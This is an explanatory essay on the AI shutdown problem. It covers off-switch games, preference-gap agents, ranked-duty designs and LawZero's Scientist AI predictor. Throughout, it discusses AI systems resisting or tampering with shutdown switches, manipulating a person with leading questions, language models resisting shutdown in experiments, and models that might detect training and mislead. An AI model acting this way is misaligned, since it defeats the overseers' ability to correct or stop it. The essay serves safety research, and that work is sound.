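If Harriet can see the full version number, she should approve on version 1.1 as well, because the +3 for type B outweighs the −2 for type A. She then judges type B code better, since she stops only the −5, but type A code worse, since she refuses the +1 and approves the −2. Robbie should now ask about type B and run type A without asking. That plan is worth 4/3 points, compared with 7/6 if Robbie always asks. Harriet's extra information raises the payoff and halves how often Robbie consults her.

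Giving Robbie less information can also make it ask less often. The longer version, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), describes an assistant that fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If there are many bugs, its help is good for either of them, so it acts alone. If there are only some, its help is good for a novice but slightly bad for an expert, so it asks. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases. Asking would let an expert refuse its help, and the loss from those refusals when there are many bugs would outweigh the gain when there are only some.

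Garber and colleagues prove that better information never lowers the payoff, provided both players use the best joint plan. Better information can increase or decrease deference, because it makes new plans possible and the best of them may involve asking more or less often.

Harriet's best plan can use the fact that Robbie asked her, since this is evidence about what it has seen. But the effects on deference persist even if she draws no conclusion from being asked. In that case, giving her more information can lower the payoff, so Robbie might have an incentive to keep her less informed. I take this more seriously than the reversals in the other examples, because people often don't wonder why software is consulting them at that moment.

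### Letting them talk

An obvious remedy is for Robbie to tell Harriet what it has seen. In the original file example, if Robbie can say whether the code is legacy or modern, Harriet can make the right decision in all four cases, so Robbie can always defer and the payoff rises from 1.75 to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always defers. If the human can communicate everything she has observed, there is a best plan in which the assistant never defers.

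Partial communication is less reliable. Garber and colleagues claim that adding one possible message can take an assistant from always asking to hardly ever asking. In their example, the assistant sees one common situation or either of two rare ones. If it can't send messages, its best plan is to always ask, which is worth 7.5 points. If it can choose between two messages, it can get 9.75 points by acting alone in the common situation and asking only in the rare ones, where it also says which one it is facing. With three messages, it can report exactly what it sees, and always asking is best again.

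The payoffs in the longer version don't quite prove the claim. With two messages, Robbie can get 9.75 points by always asking, using one message for one of the rare situations and the other for everything else. That is the same score it gets by asking rarely. Raising one of the payoffs by half makes asking rarely the better plan, and always asking is still best when Robbie can't send any information, so the claim is correct.

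Freedman and Gleave find a different problem with limited communication. Suppose Robbie has 100 rounds in which to book hotels for Harriet. A night at the Grand is worth −1 to her and a night at the Plaza is worth +1, but Robbie doesn't know this. It proposes the Grand. Harriet can only approve the booking or switch Robbie off, so she switches it off. Robbie correctly concludes that the Grand isn't worth booking. But 99 rounds remain and some other hotel might be good, so it stays on and proposes the Plaza next. Harriet made no mistake, but Robbie disobeyed her shutdown order because it could mean either "not this hotel" or "stop altogether".

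Freedman and Gleave solve this by adding a third answer, "wait". If Harriet chooses shutdown when she could have told Robbie to wait, Robbie has no reason to stay on. They also note that assistants that fail this way usually pause or act cautiously, and seldom carry out the plan the person has just rejected, and they suggest that corrigibility "may fail gracefully". That description fits the robot with 99 rounds left, but not Carey's faulty assistant, which goes ahead with the booking Harriet tried to stop.

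Communication may also lower the pair's payoff. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), a later game in which both sides have private information, each request reduces that payoff, and so does each intervention by the human. A request therefore leaves the pair worse off if she lets the action proceed, and better off only if her correction is worth more than both deductions.

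Garber and colleagues don't know how often cases like theirs arise in practice. They chose their examples to prove that certain outcomes are possible, and those examples depend on specific payoffs. The basic conflict in the file example is much less contrived, since it requires only that each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't. Overman and Bayati consider the result directly relevant to people overseeing systems more capable than themselves.

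### Four conditions for shutting down when it matters

Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever the person would be better off if it did, judged by what she can observe. It may also shut down when it doesn't need to. They prove that an assistance-game agent is shutdown aligned if it meets four conditions:

- The agent knows the person's preferences when it decides whether to shut down.
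- Its decision determines whether it actually shuts down.
- The person never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better.
- The agent knows everything the person has observed.

The sign error violates the condition about knowing her preferences. Robbie might learn from Harriet that θ is 1, but it would still think this makes the expensive room worth 54. Learning θ is not enough, because the proof also assumes that the agent calculates with the right utility function.

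Carey and Everitt give another example of an agent that misreads a person's preferences, because its model of her behaviour is wrong. Suppose Harriet wants one of three holidays, and Robbie can ask her a leading question that it believes will shift her answer one place down the list. Asking the leading question gives Robbie a small bonus, so it does so and then moves her answer back one place. If the question doesn't influence her, Robbie books the wrong holiday every time and the expected value is −2/3. An assistant that asked plainly and did as she said would get +2/3 whether or not leading questions influence her.

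Private information violates two conditions: that Robbie knows everything Harriet has observed, and that she never requests shutdown needlessly. Robbie can't see her version number, and on version 1.0 she would refuse legacy code worth +3 because she doesn't know it is legacy code.

These conditions are sufficient for shutdown alignment but not necessary. If Harriet can observe only her version number, Robbie's best plan in the original file example is worth 1.5 points to her on version 1.0 and 2 points on version 2.0. Both are better than shutting down, so Robbie counts as shutdown aligned even though it runs code she would have refused. Carey and Everitt's stricter standard, shutdown instructability, rules this out because it requires the agent to shut down whenever she tells it to.

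## The robot with no stake in shutdown: indifference, preference gaps and ranked duties

In the off-switch game, Robbie accepts shutdown because it expects Harriet's answer to lead to a better result than its own choice. Other designs change how much Robbie cares about staying on, so its acceptance doesn't depend on her answer being good.

### A robot that values everything equally

Suppose Robbie scores every outcome at 0, so that a room Harriet loves, a room she hates and no room at all are the same to it. Booking at once and switching itself off are both worth 0. Deferring is worth 0 too, whatever the chance that she approves, so

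Δ = E[πU] − max(E[U], 0) = 0 − max(0, 0) = 0.

A Robbie that is certain its action is worth +10 is also indifferent between acting and deferring to Harriet (Δ = 0) if she never makes mistakes. If she might make one, it prefers to act without giving her the chance to switch it off. A Robbie that values nothing stays indifferent however often she errs, so it would have no reason to keep the switch from a toddler.

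The robot's choice then depends on its rule for breaking ties. Suppose the room is worth between −40 and +60 to Harriet, as before. If Robbie picks at random among its three moves, she gets an average of (10 + 0 + 18)/3, or about 9.3 points. If its software takes the first option on a list that begins with "book", it never asks her and she gets 10. If the rule is to defer whenever there is a tie, she gets 18, as much as from a robot that was trying to help. But in that case the programmers have written the good behaviour into the tie rule, much as Carey's programmers hard-coded the response to a shutdown order. The game also makes this robot look more useful than it is, because the robot starts with a sensible booking to propose. A robot that clicked at random on web pages would hardly ever find a hotel, and it wouldn't repair a broken off switch.

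Now suppose that disabling the switch gains Robbie 0.01 points, perhaps because a programmer gave it a tiny reward for finishing quickly. Deferring is still worth 0, so Δ is −0.01. Robbie disables the switch every time, because a maximiser chooses the higher-scoring option however small the difference. If disabling the switch lost it 0.01 points instead, Robbie would always leave the switch alone.

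### A system that doesn't know about its switch

An agent can have strong preferences and still be easy to turn off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. People can say with some confidence that MuZero doesn't know they could shut it down, and that it couldn't stop them. It shuts down when they want it to, whatever its preferences.

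A Robbie that scored the room at +10 but didn't know off switches existed would be safe in the same way. It would put the chance of someone pressing one at zero, so it would see no gain in preventing that. But an assistant has to know a lot about the world to be useful. Thornley notes that AI companies are giving agents web browsers, robot limbs and ways of talking to people, and an agent could use any of these to prevent a shutdown. So he asks what an agent that knows about the switch would have to want in order to leave it alone.

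### Why exact indifference is rare

Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. His first theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't mind button manipulation for its own sake. Such an agent is safe only if it has no preference between what would happen with the button pressed and what would happen with it unpressed. If it prefers the unpressed outcome, it reliably tries to prevent a press, and if it prefers the pressed outcome, it reliably tries to cause one.

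His second theorem shows that this seldom happens if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts may have a short life or a long one, and may discover 0 to 5 facts in either. Within each length of life, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a long life with 3 facts to that same short life. So it has a reason to interfere with the button in at least 30 of the pairs.

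A third theorem concerns patient agents, which will give something up now for more later, as any useful agent must. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. It would then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101 tomorrow. The effort of resisting shutdown therefore can't be relied on to deter a patient agent.

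Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, proposed adding a correcting term to the agent's utility so that the agent always values being shut down and continuing to run equally. This method, the utility indifference that Carey examined, fails if bypassing the switch brings even a slight gain.

### Preference gaps

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to drop completeness. He explains the idea with ice cream. Someone who prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint may have no preference between pistachio and plain mint. If she were exactly indifferent between those two, adding chips to the mint would make her choose it over pistachio. But she may still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one of the options. Utility numbers can't represent it, because pistachio would need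 the same number as both kinds of mint, and she prefers one of them to the other.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose randomly between them. He proposes to train agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length, a condition he abbreviates to POST. Such an agent may have any preference between two lives that end at the same moment, but it has none between lives that end at different moments, however much either is improved.

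An agent is seldom sure how long it will run. Thornley proves that POST, with some further conditions, implies a rule he calls Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent works out how well an option would turn out for each possible length of life, then adds up these values without weighting them by how likely each length is. It behaves like someone who is certain that she can't affect when she will die.

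Take the Robbie that is certain the room is worth +10 and thinks there is a 25% chance that Harriet will switch it off before the booking goes through. By spending 1 point of effort on the switch, it could cut that chance to 1%:

| | Leave the switch | Tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
| Value if Harriet switches Robbie off first | 0 | −1 |
| Value if Robbie stays on | 10 | 9 |
| Expected utility | 7.5 | 8.9 |
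| Sum under Neutrality+ | 10 | 8 |

A neutral Robbie leaves the switch alone, whereas an ordinary maximiser tampers with it. This doesn't depend on Harriet's judgement or on any doubt about what she wants. Thornley points out that even an agent that cared only about paperclips would accept shutdown under this rule. A robot with a sign error would therefore accept it too, which is an advantage over an assistance game.

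The rule doesn't always prevent tampering. If tampering used no time or energy, both columns would add up to 10 and Robbie might do either. Thornley relies on the fact that interfering with a button usually uses some. If tampering brought a benefit of 0.01 whether or not Robbie stayed on, the sum would be 10.02 and Robbie would tamper every time. A preference gap removes the reward for staying on longer, but it doesn't remove other reasons to tamper, such as wanting the button's parts.

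A neutral Robbie also has a reason to hurry. If it uses the instant-booking website, the room is worth 10 even if she switches Robbie off a moment later, so the sum across both lengths of life rises from 10 to 20. If Robbie counts both lengths equally, it would give up as much as 5 points to use the website, while the ordinary maximiser would give up only 2.5. Robbie doesn't mind shutdown, but it still wants the booking, and the rule gives it no reason to leave her time to object.

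Another worry is that an agent with preference gaps can trade itself into a worse position. It might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint, without ever choosing something it liked less than what it had. To avoid this, the agent might fill in its missing preferences. Thornley replies that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers think sticking to the plan would be irrational, but engineers only need to be able to train an agent to do it.

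### Training a robot to be neutral

An alternative is to train agents to dislike resisting shutdown, but Thornley doubts that anyone could tell whether the dislike was general and strong enough. An agent that has learned not to block a button might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Whether an action counts as resistance also depends on what people want, since an assistant that avoids shutdown by deceiving Harriet is resisting but one that avoids it by doing good work isn't. Choosing randomly between different lengths of life is much simpler to learn.

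In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a training method for this in gridworlds, small grids where an agent collects coins. In one grid, the agent can either reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown or press a button that delays shutdown by one step and reach a coin worth 4 instead. It plays the grid many times without remembering earlier rounds, and it earns less for repeating a shutdown time it has already chosen often. Its best strategy is therefore to press the button half the time and take the most valuable coin it can reach each time.

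The researchers scored neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its choices, and usefulness by the share of available coins it collected given the length it had chosen. On 200 grids that the agents hadn't seen in training, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored about 0.75 on both measures and were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained in the ordinary way. A language model answering multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. A summary on the forum LessWrong, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes a harder test in which four language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Compared with ordinary training, the training lowered the share of answers in which the models paid by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when the benefit was small.

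These results show that the pattern can be learned and carries over to new grids, but not whether it would hold in an agent that could really resist. The larger drop when the benefit was small is also a little worrying, because the size of the benefit shouldn't affect an agent with a true preference gap.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the usefulness score does not show how many points an agent gives up by being neutral. In the grid above, an agent that always presses the button collects 4 points and a neutral one averages 3. If the distant coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would average 201, and both would still get the maximum usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "useful", but an agent that did well on that measure would have to prefer the longer life.

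Coin-tossing of this kind needn't happen in the wider world, where nearly every option leaves some chance of every length of life and Neutrality+ applies. But the loss still occurs there. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral Robbie wouldn't spend a minute charging itself just to be running when the good rooms come up for sale, even though Harriet would have wanted it to.

### Preferences that depend on the order

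Thorstad also thinks Thornley's theorems describe the wrong moment, because nobody in them has yet asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. A request could change an agent's choice in two ways. It might be evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, but then it changes the choice only if the agent still has something to learn from it. Or the agent might simply prefer obeying an order to ignoring one.

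If the agent just prefers obeying, the designers have to decide how strong that preference should be. Suppose Robbie gets 50 points for complying with a shutdown order. That is enough when the room is worth 10, but the Robbie with the sign error can believe that the expensive room is worth 54. A large enough estimate of the task's value will outweigh any finite bonus.

In their December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the preference must be infinitely stronger than any preference about the task. They reach this by treating shutdown as an assistance game in which each act comes with an instruction. Harriet prefers Robbie off if she has said "shut down" and on if she has said "don't", so no fixed score for being off can be right. Their robot compares two options first by whether they comply with her instruction, and looks at the task only if they tie on that. Complying with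 no room booked then beats evading the order with a room worth 54, or 54 million. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean, because no number of task points ever adds up to one act of compliance. (The incomplete preferences in the paper's title are Harriet's. Thornley gives the gaps to the robot.)

This ranking puts the order ahead of booking a room, provided that Robbie has understood the order correctly. But it creates a problem when Robbie is uncertain whether it will comply. If checking the phone line again would raise its chance of complying from 99.98% to 99.99%, Robbie will check the line rather than book a room, and there may always be another check to make. The task would affect Robbie's choice only when it could do nothing more to improve that chance, even slightly.

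Telling a system that an instruction has priority doesn't by itself make the system rank it first. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned language models that requesting the next maths problem would shut them down. A plain instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% in OpenAI's GPT-5, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. According to Benavoli and colleagues, most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's messages. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply, so confusion about the instructions may account for much of it.

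### Nayebi's five scores

Nayebi ranks duties with large finite weights, and avoids the 54-point problem by capping what the task can be worth. The robot maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights below are the smallest whole numbers that meet his conditions if the room is worth between −60 and +60 and any side effect counts in full:

| Score | What earns it | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
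| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | −1 to +1 | 243 |
| Switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, less if that changes | −1 to 0 | 123 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | −1 to +1 | 122 |
| Low impact | 0 if the robot leaves the prospects of a set of other goals unchanged, less if it alters them | −1 to 0 | 121 |
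| Task | The value of the room | −60 to +60 | 1 |

The proof for a single round swaps one choice for another. If Robbie waits instead of booking at once, its deference score rises from −1 to +1, which adds 2 × 243 = 486 to its total score. At worst, the swap could also turn a true statement into a lie (a loss of 244), cause a full side effect (121) and replace the best room with the worst (120). These losses total 485, so waiting still scores 1 higher. Similar swaps show that the best policy never lies and never has an avoidable side effect. Within those limits, Robbie pursues the task.

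This holds whatever Harriet knows and however often she is wrong. Neth's confident Robbie booked without asking to save 0.32 points, but no such saving can outweigh a duty worth hundreds. For the same reason, Nayebi's Robbie would hand the switch to the toddler. His proof that a robot can accept correction without benefiting anyone uses a person who approves everything. If the action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, the robot asks, the person approves, and she gets −2 every time. To guarantee that people are no worse off with the robot, he assumes that the overseer always refuses when her evidence favours shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average.

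The result about the switch is weaker than it looks, because the only move that disables the switch in the one-round game is acting at once, and the deference score already rules that out. None of Nayebi's three conditions includes the weight on switch access. The low-impact score may also work against Harriet. If an approved booking counts as a side effect, Robbie could score better by telling her true but discouraging things about the hotel until she refuses. The proof assumes that a truthful message with no impact is always available.

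Nayebi extends the result to scores that the robot has learned imperfectly, and bounds the chance of a failure by a multiple of the error. The theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation, although his abstract describes the error as an average, which is what machine learning usually controls. A robot could estimate the deference score well almost everywhere but get its sign wrong in one rare case, and the bound would then be too large to be useful.

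The argument against fixed objectives applies again when the game lasts many rounds. Robbie earns 243 points each time it waits for an answer, and if those points stop at shutdown, it has a reason to stay on so that it can keep asking. Nayebi's proof deals with this by requiring the gain from behaving well in one round to exceed any difference it could make to later rewards. This works only if the robot gives future rewards very little weight. He says that a reward one step away must count for less than a third of a present one, unless the designers also cap the rewards. But his conditions also require the other three safety weights to be larger than the weight on low impact, which lowers the limit to a tenth. An assistant that discounts the future this heavily would struggle with tasks that require planning ahead, such as organising a holiday.

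Copies that the robot makes of itself must inherit all five scores. Nayebi proves that if an attacker changes the scores, no general method can determine whether the altered robot will ever misbehave, because such a method could also determine whether any computer program eventually stops, which is impossible. Checking whether the robot misbehaves within a fixed number of steps is feasible.

### Which of these robots has an objective

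If having a goal means preferring one outcome to another, as the LawZero group defines it, only the Robbie that scores everything at 0 has no goal. MuZero has a goal but no information that anybody could interrupt it. The neutral Robbie prefers to get the room as strongly as any other Robbie does, and lacks only a preference about how long it runs. Armstrong's correcting term adds reward to make the robot indifferent about the switch, and leaves its other aims in place.

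Nayebi and Benavoli et al. both give the robot an extra preference instead of removing one. Nayebi's robot sums its five scores and maximises the total, so it has a full objective, most of which is to ask permission. Nayebi nevertheless presents the scores as an alternative to a single reward.

All of these designs can work without the robot being uncertain about what Harriet wants. They depend on the designers installing the right indifference or ranking, and Harriet's answers can't correct a mistake in either. The one robot without a goal is also the one that does no useful work, because only preferences could have led it to choose a useful action. A predictor with no objective would need some other way of selecting its answers.

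## The Scientist AI predictor: a system meant to have no objective

The central component of LawZero's proposed Scientist AI is a predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. The predictor is meant to choose the answer that best fits a fixed body of evidence. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the predictor might return 0.05. Unlike a robot that scores every outcome equally, which has no basis for choosing a useful action, the predictor can choose 0.05 over 0.5 because 0.05 fits the weather records better.

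Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are what a system can do. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, and intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. They argue that removing any one of these makes a system much less risky. An intelligent system with goals but no affordances can't affect the world, and one with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them toward any particular outcome. LawZero wants the Scientist AI to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

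Limiting the ways the predictor can act gives less protection than it may seem to, because people act on what they read. A predictor that can only print numbers could still cause everyone to leave a hotel by printing the wrong number. Most of the safety therefore has to come from the predictor having no goals.

### Separating facts from claims

People write most text for a purpose, such as selling a room or winning an argument. A language model trained to continue such text learns how people pursue their purposes. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that this is one source of implicit agency, goal-directed behaviour that the designers didn't specify. Another source is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results. Explicit agency is visible in the program, for example as a loop that keeps prompting a model until it finishes a task.

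LawZero's remedy for the imitation is to rewrite the training data, which it calls contextualisation. If a hotel's website says "the room is quiet", the dataset records that the website said so on a certain date. The dataset states something as fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven result. Whether the room is quiet is a hidden variable that the predictor must estimate from all the records together.

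For example, suppose that half of all hotel rooms are quiet, and that reviewers call a quiet room quiet 90% of the time and a noisy room quiet 60% of the time. Then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% of reviews call the room quiet, so a model that imitates reviews should write "quiet" three times in four. But a room that a reviewer called quiet has only a 0.45/0.75 = 60% chance of being quiet. The predictor should return 0.6 when someone asks whether such a room is quiet, and 0.75 only when someone asks how likely a reviewer is to call a room quiet.

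A second component, the explainer, helps the predictor learn about hidden facts. It suggests facts that might explain a record, and the predictor assigns them probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires one of the suggestions to be that the claim in the record is true. For the review, the explainer must suggest that the room is quiet, and it might also suggest that the hotel paid the reviewer.

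A predictor trained this way may not learn what a plain statement of fact means in areas where the data contain hardly any such statements. Bengio and colleagues expect that it will, because one fact can explain many claims more simply than a separate story for each. They present this as an assumption to test experimentally. They also list requirements for contextualisation but don't yet have a finished method for doing it.

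### Training towards the evidence

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. Its designers choose a prior P₀ over possible explanations of the world, favouring simpler ones, and a fixed dataset Dₙ of n records, which together determine the posterior Pₙ. If Q(y | x) is the predictor's answer to "how likely is y, given x?", training minimises a loss J(Q) that is zero only when

Q(y | x) = Pₙ(y | x) for every question.

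Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest to the extent that it approximates this target. An honest predictor can be wrong if it has too little data or a poor prior, but its answers don't depend on how useful their effects would be. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over so many statements, so a real predictor would only approximate it, and the arguments for its accuracy assume large amounts of data and computing power.

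The predictor is also stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory between questions. This makes it harder for the predictor to carry out a plan over many answers. The protection is partial because the software that sends the questions may include a history of earlier questions with each new one.

The most distinctive requirement is consequence invariance, which means that developers must not reward, rank or select a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. Suppose one version of the predictor gives Harriet a 60% chance of being glad of the room, and another gives her 90%. The second version might lead to more bookings, but the developers can't use bookings to choose between them. The ban covers good effects too, so they can't reward a version for keeping Harriet out of bad hotels. They can only compare each version's answers with what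 the existing data support.

The predictor may still learn about consequences. It can estimate what would happen if Harriet booked the room, or if she read a particular forecast. After her trip, the developers can add a record of it to a larger dataset for a later predictor, but they can't use the outcome to score the predictor that advised her.

### The predictor in the off-switch game

In the off-switch game, Robbie's incentive to defer depends on U, the value of the room to Harriet. The predictor can estimate U but doesn't try to obtain it as a payoff. It also has no booking to propose, so it has nothing to defer about. Setting every payoff to zero would describe the indifferent robot, not the predictor, which chooses among probabilities rather than moves.

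The predictor's confidence therefore doesn't affect whether it accepts shutdown. With a range of −40 to +60, it should report a 60% chance that Harriet would be glad of the room, and with a range of −10 to +90, it should report 90%. For Robbie, the same change cut the gain from asking a faultless Harriet from 8 points to half a point. Her error rate doesn't affect the predictor's behavior either. It can put the chance that she mistakenly refuses a good room at 2% and still have no reason to prevent the refusal.

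The predictor also avoids the step in the argument from fully updated deference where a robot that is unsure of people's wishes has a reason to stay on until it has learned them. Fornasiere and colleagues describe two theories that fit all past observations equally well. An agent might run an experiment to find out which is right, but the predictor averages over both and has no drive to find out. Even if one question to Harriet would resolve its uncertainty, it has no reason to stay on to ask her.

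LawZero expects the predictor to treat the words "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote them, which should make it harder to manipulate. It would presumably treat "shut down" the same way rather than obey it, so someone has to turn it off from outside. A predictor that works as intended won't resist, but it also won't repair a broken off switch or report the fault unless asked, so it has only part of what Soares and colleagues meant by corrigibility.

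Bengio and colleagues treat releasing a prediction as an action, because it can change what happens next. They attribute this action to the scaffold, the ordinary software around the predictor that selects which questions to send it and which answers to release. If the scaffold pursues goals, the whole system can be an agent even though the predictor isn't one.

### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

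All of this assumes that training produces the predictor its designers want. Bengio and colleagues also try to limit the probability that training produces a dangerous one, which they define in terms of a guardrail. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

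A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to its log-odds.

Their main theorem says that, at every step of training,

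Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To define the two factors, they sort all possible predictors into bands with similar values of the training loss.

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within any band.

Here is an example with invented numbers and only two bands:

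| | High-loss band | Low-loss band |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction dangerous before training | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Increase caused by training | 50 times | 20 times |
| Fraction dangerous after training | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Share of training runs that end here | 10% | 90% |

R_shell is one in a million, the larger of the two starting fractions, and C_bad is 50, the larger of the two increases. The bound is therefore 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. The actual probability is 0.1 × 1/200,000 + 0.9 × 1/50,000, or about 1 in 54,000. The bound is higher because the larger fraction and the larger increase come from different bands. If training could multiply the fraction by a million, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability.

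The proof applies the same calculation to any number of bands. Within each band, the fraction of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands is also at most C_bad × R_shell. Consequence invariance gives a reason to expect C_bad to be small, although the calculation doesn't use it. If developers never reward a predictor for its effects, training has no direct signal that leads towards the dangerous predictors.

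### What the bound assumes

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if it misjudges 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

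That calculation depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. A predictor that never learned that a chatbot's replies can affect anyone's mood would rate every reply as safe, and this one gap would cause all 10,000 errors together. If one predictor in a hundred had the gap, the relevant fraction would be 0.01. Carey's assistant had a similar problem, since a single wrong sign made it misjudge every case in which the expensive room was a mistake.

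Bengio and colleagues say their theorem doesn't assume independence, and they offer a more careful argument from geometry. One can picture a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions, ten of which matter for a certain harm, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. On average, those ten dimensions account for a hundredth of the arrow's squared length. If a predictor is dangerous only when those ten dimensions account for at least a tenth, then fewer than one in 10^31 predictors would be dangerous, by the paper's formula.

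Real networks needn't make errors equally in every direction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is weaker if the harmful errors lie in directions where many predictors have almost the same loss. A shared gap in knowledge could produce such errors. They require a substantial share of the training questions to be about harm, which should increase the loss from such gaps, but we can't infer from this requirement how many networks would have them.

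The main claims differ in how well the paper supports them:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model |
| R_shell is small | Assumed, with an argument from geometry |
| C_bad is small | Assumed, because training doesn't reward effects |
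| The guardrail keeps total harm within the limit when it uses the exact posterior | Assumed |
| The prior and data are not slanted towards harm | Assumed |
| Plain statements of fact keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with proposed tests |

The guardrail assumption is needed because many answers can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add too much. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's estimates rather than by what would really happen, so a predictor that sends people to a hotel with a faulty boiler doesn't count as dangerous if nothing in the data suggests the fault. The argument isn't meant to cover isolated honest mistakes, people who deliberately misuse a good predictor, or several predictors that interact.

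These gaps are large for anyone who wants a guarantee. The theorem identifies the quantities that would have to be small, but most of the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking they are small.

### Whether accuracy could become a goal

A system trained to predict well might learn to make the world match its predictions. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses on purpose. Training could favour the same behaviour in a predictor if it rewarded forecasts that later came true.

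Bengio and colleagues reply that training compares the predictor's answers only with a fixed dataset. Emptying a hotel to make a forecast come true wouldn't improve the predictor's score, because the dataset was complete before it made the forecast. The fixed-dataset rule also bars developers from choosing among saved versions of the predictor by how accurate each version's forecasts were after release.

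The reply works for a single training run, but it is hard to apply across many. If LawZero replaced a version whose forecasts had gone badly with one whose forecasts had gone well, the outcomes of earlier answers would influence the choice of predictor, which the design also forbids. An organisation that publishes forecasts would have to be very disciplined to ignore how they turned out, and its customers probably wouldn't ignore it.

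### Goals that training never rewarded

A goal might also arise by accident. Training could produce an inner optimiser, a process inside the network that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own that nobody rewarded. It could answer accurately while that served its goal and mislead people when it mattered.

LawZero replies that a network with random settings has no coherent goals and neither does the exact posterior, so a goal would have to appear during training, between these two points. To cause serious harm, the goal would then have to either show up in the explanations that accompany the predictor's answers, where people might notice it, or produce a long series of coordinated errors, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be rare. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so reading the explanations isn't a complete check.

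This reply mostly repeats the assumption that R_shell and C_bad are small. A network that answered almost every question correctly but misled people on a few rare ones would still have a very low loss. Extra training on questions about harm should help, but only if those questions resemble the ones on which the network would mislead people.

It would be worse if the network could tell when it was in training. In experiments that LawZero lists among its research, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of existing language models while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it as a sign that it is being trained. The experiments don't show a model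 exploiting such a sign, and they don't involve the Scientist AI predictor.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Even an honest forecast can change what it forecasts. Suppose travellers read the predictor's estimate of the chance that the Grand will be full on Saturday. If the estimate is below 50%, nobody hurries to book, and the chance that the hotel fills is 20%. If the estimate is 50% or more, people rush to book, and the chance is 90%.

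To deal with this, Bengio and colleagues train the predictor on questions about hypothetical announcements, such as how likely the hotel is to fill if the published forecast is 20%. The scaffold then looks for a forecast q that remains correct once people have read it:

q = Q(the hotel fills | the published forecast is q).

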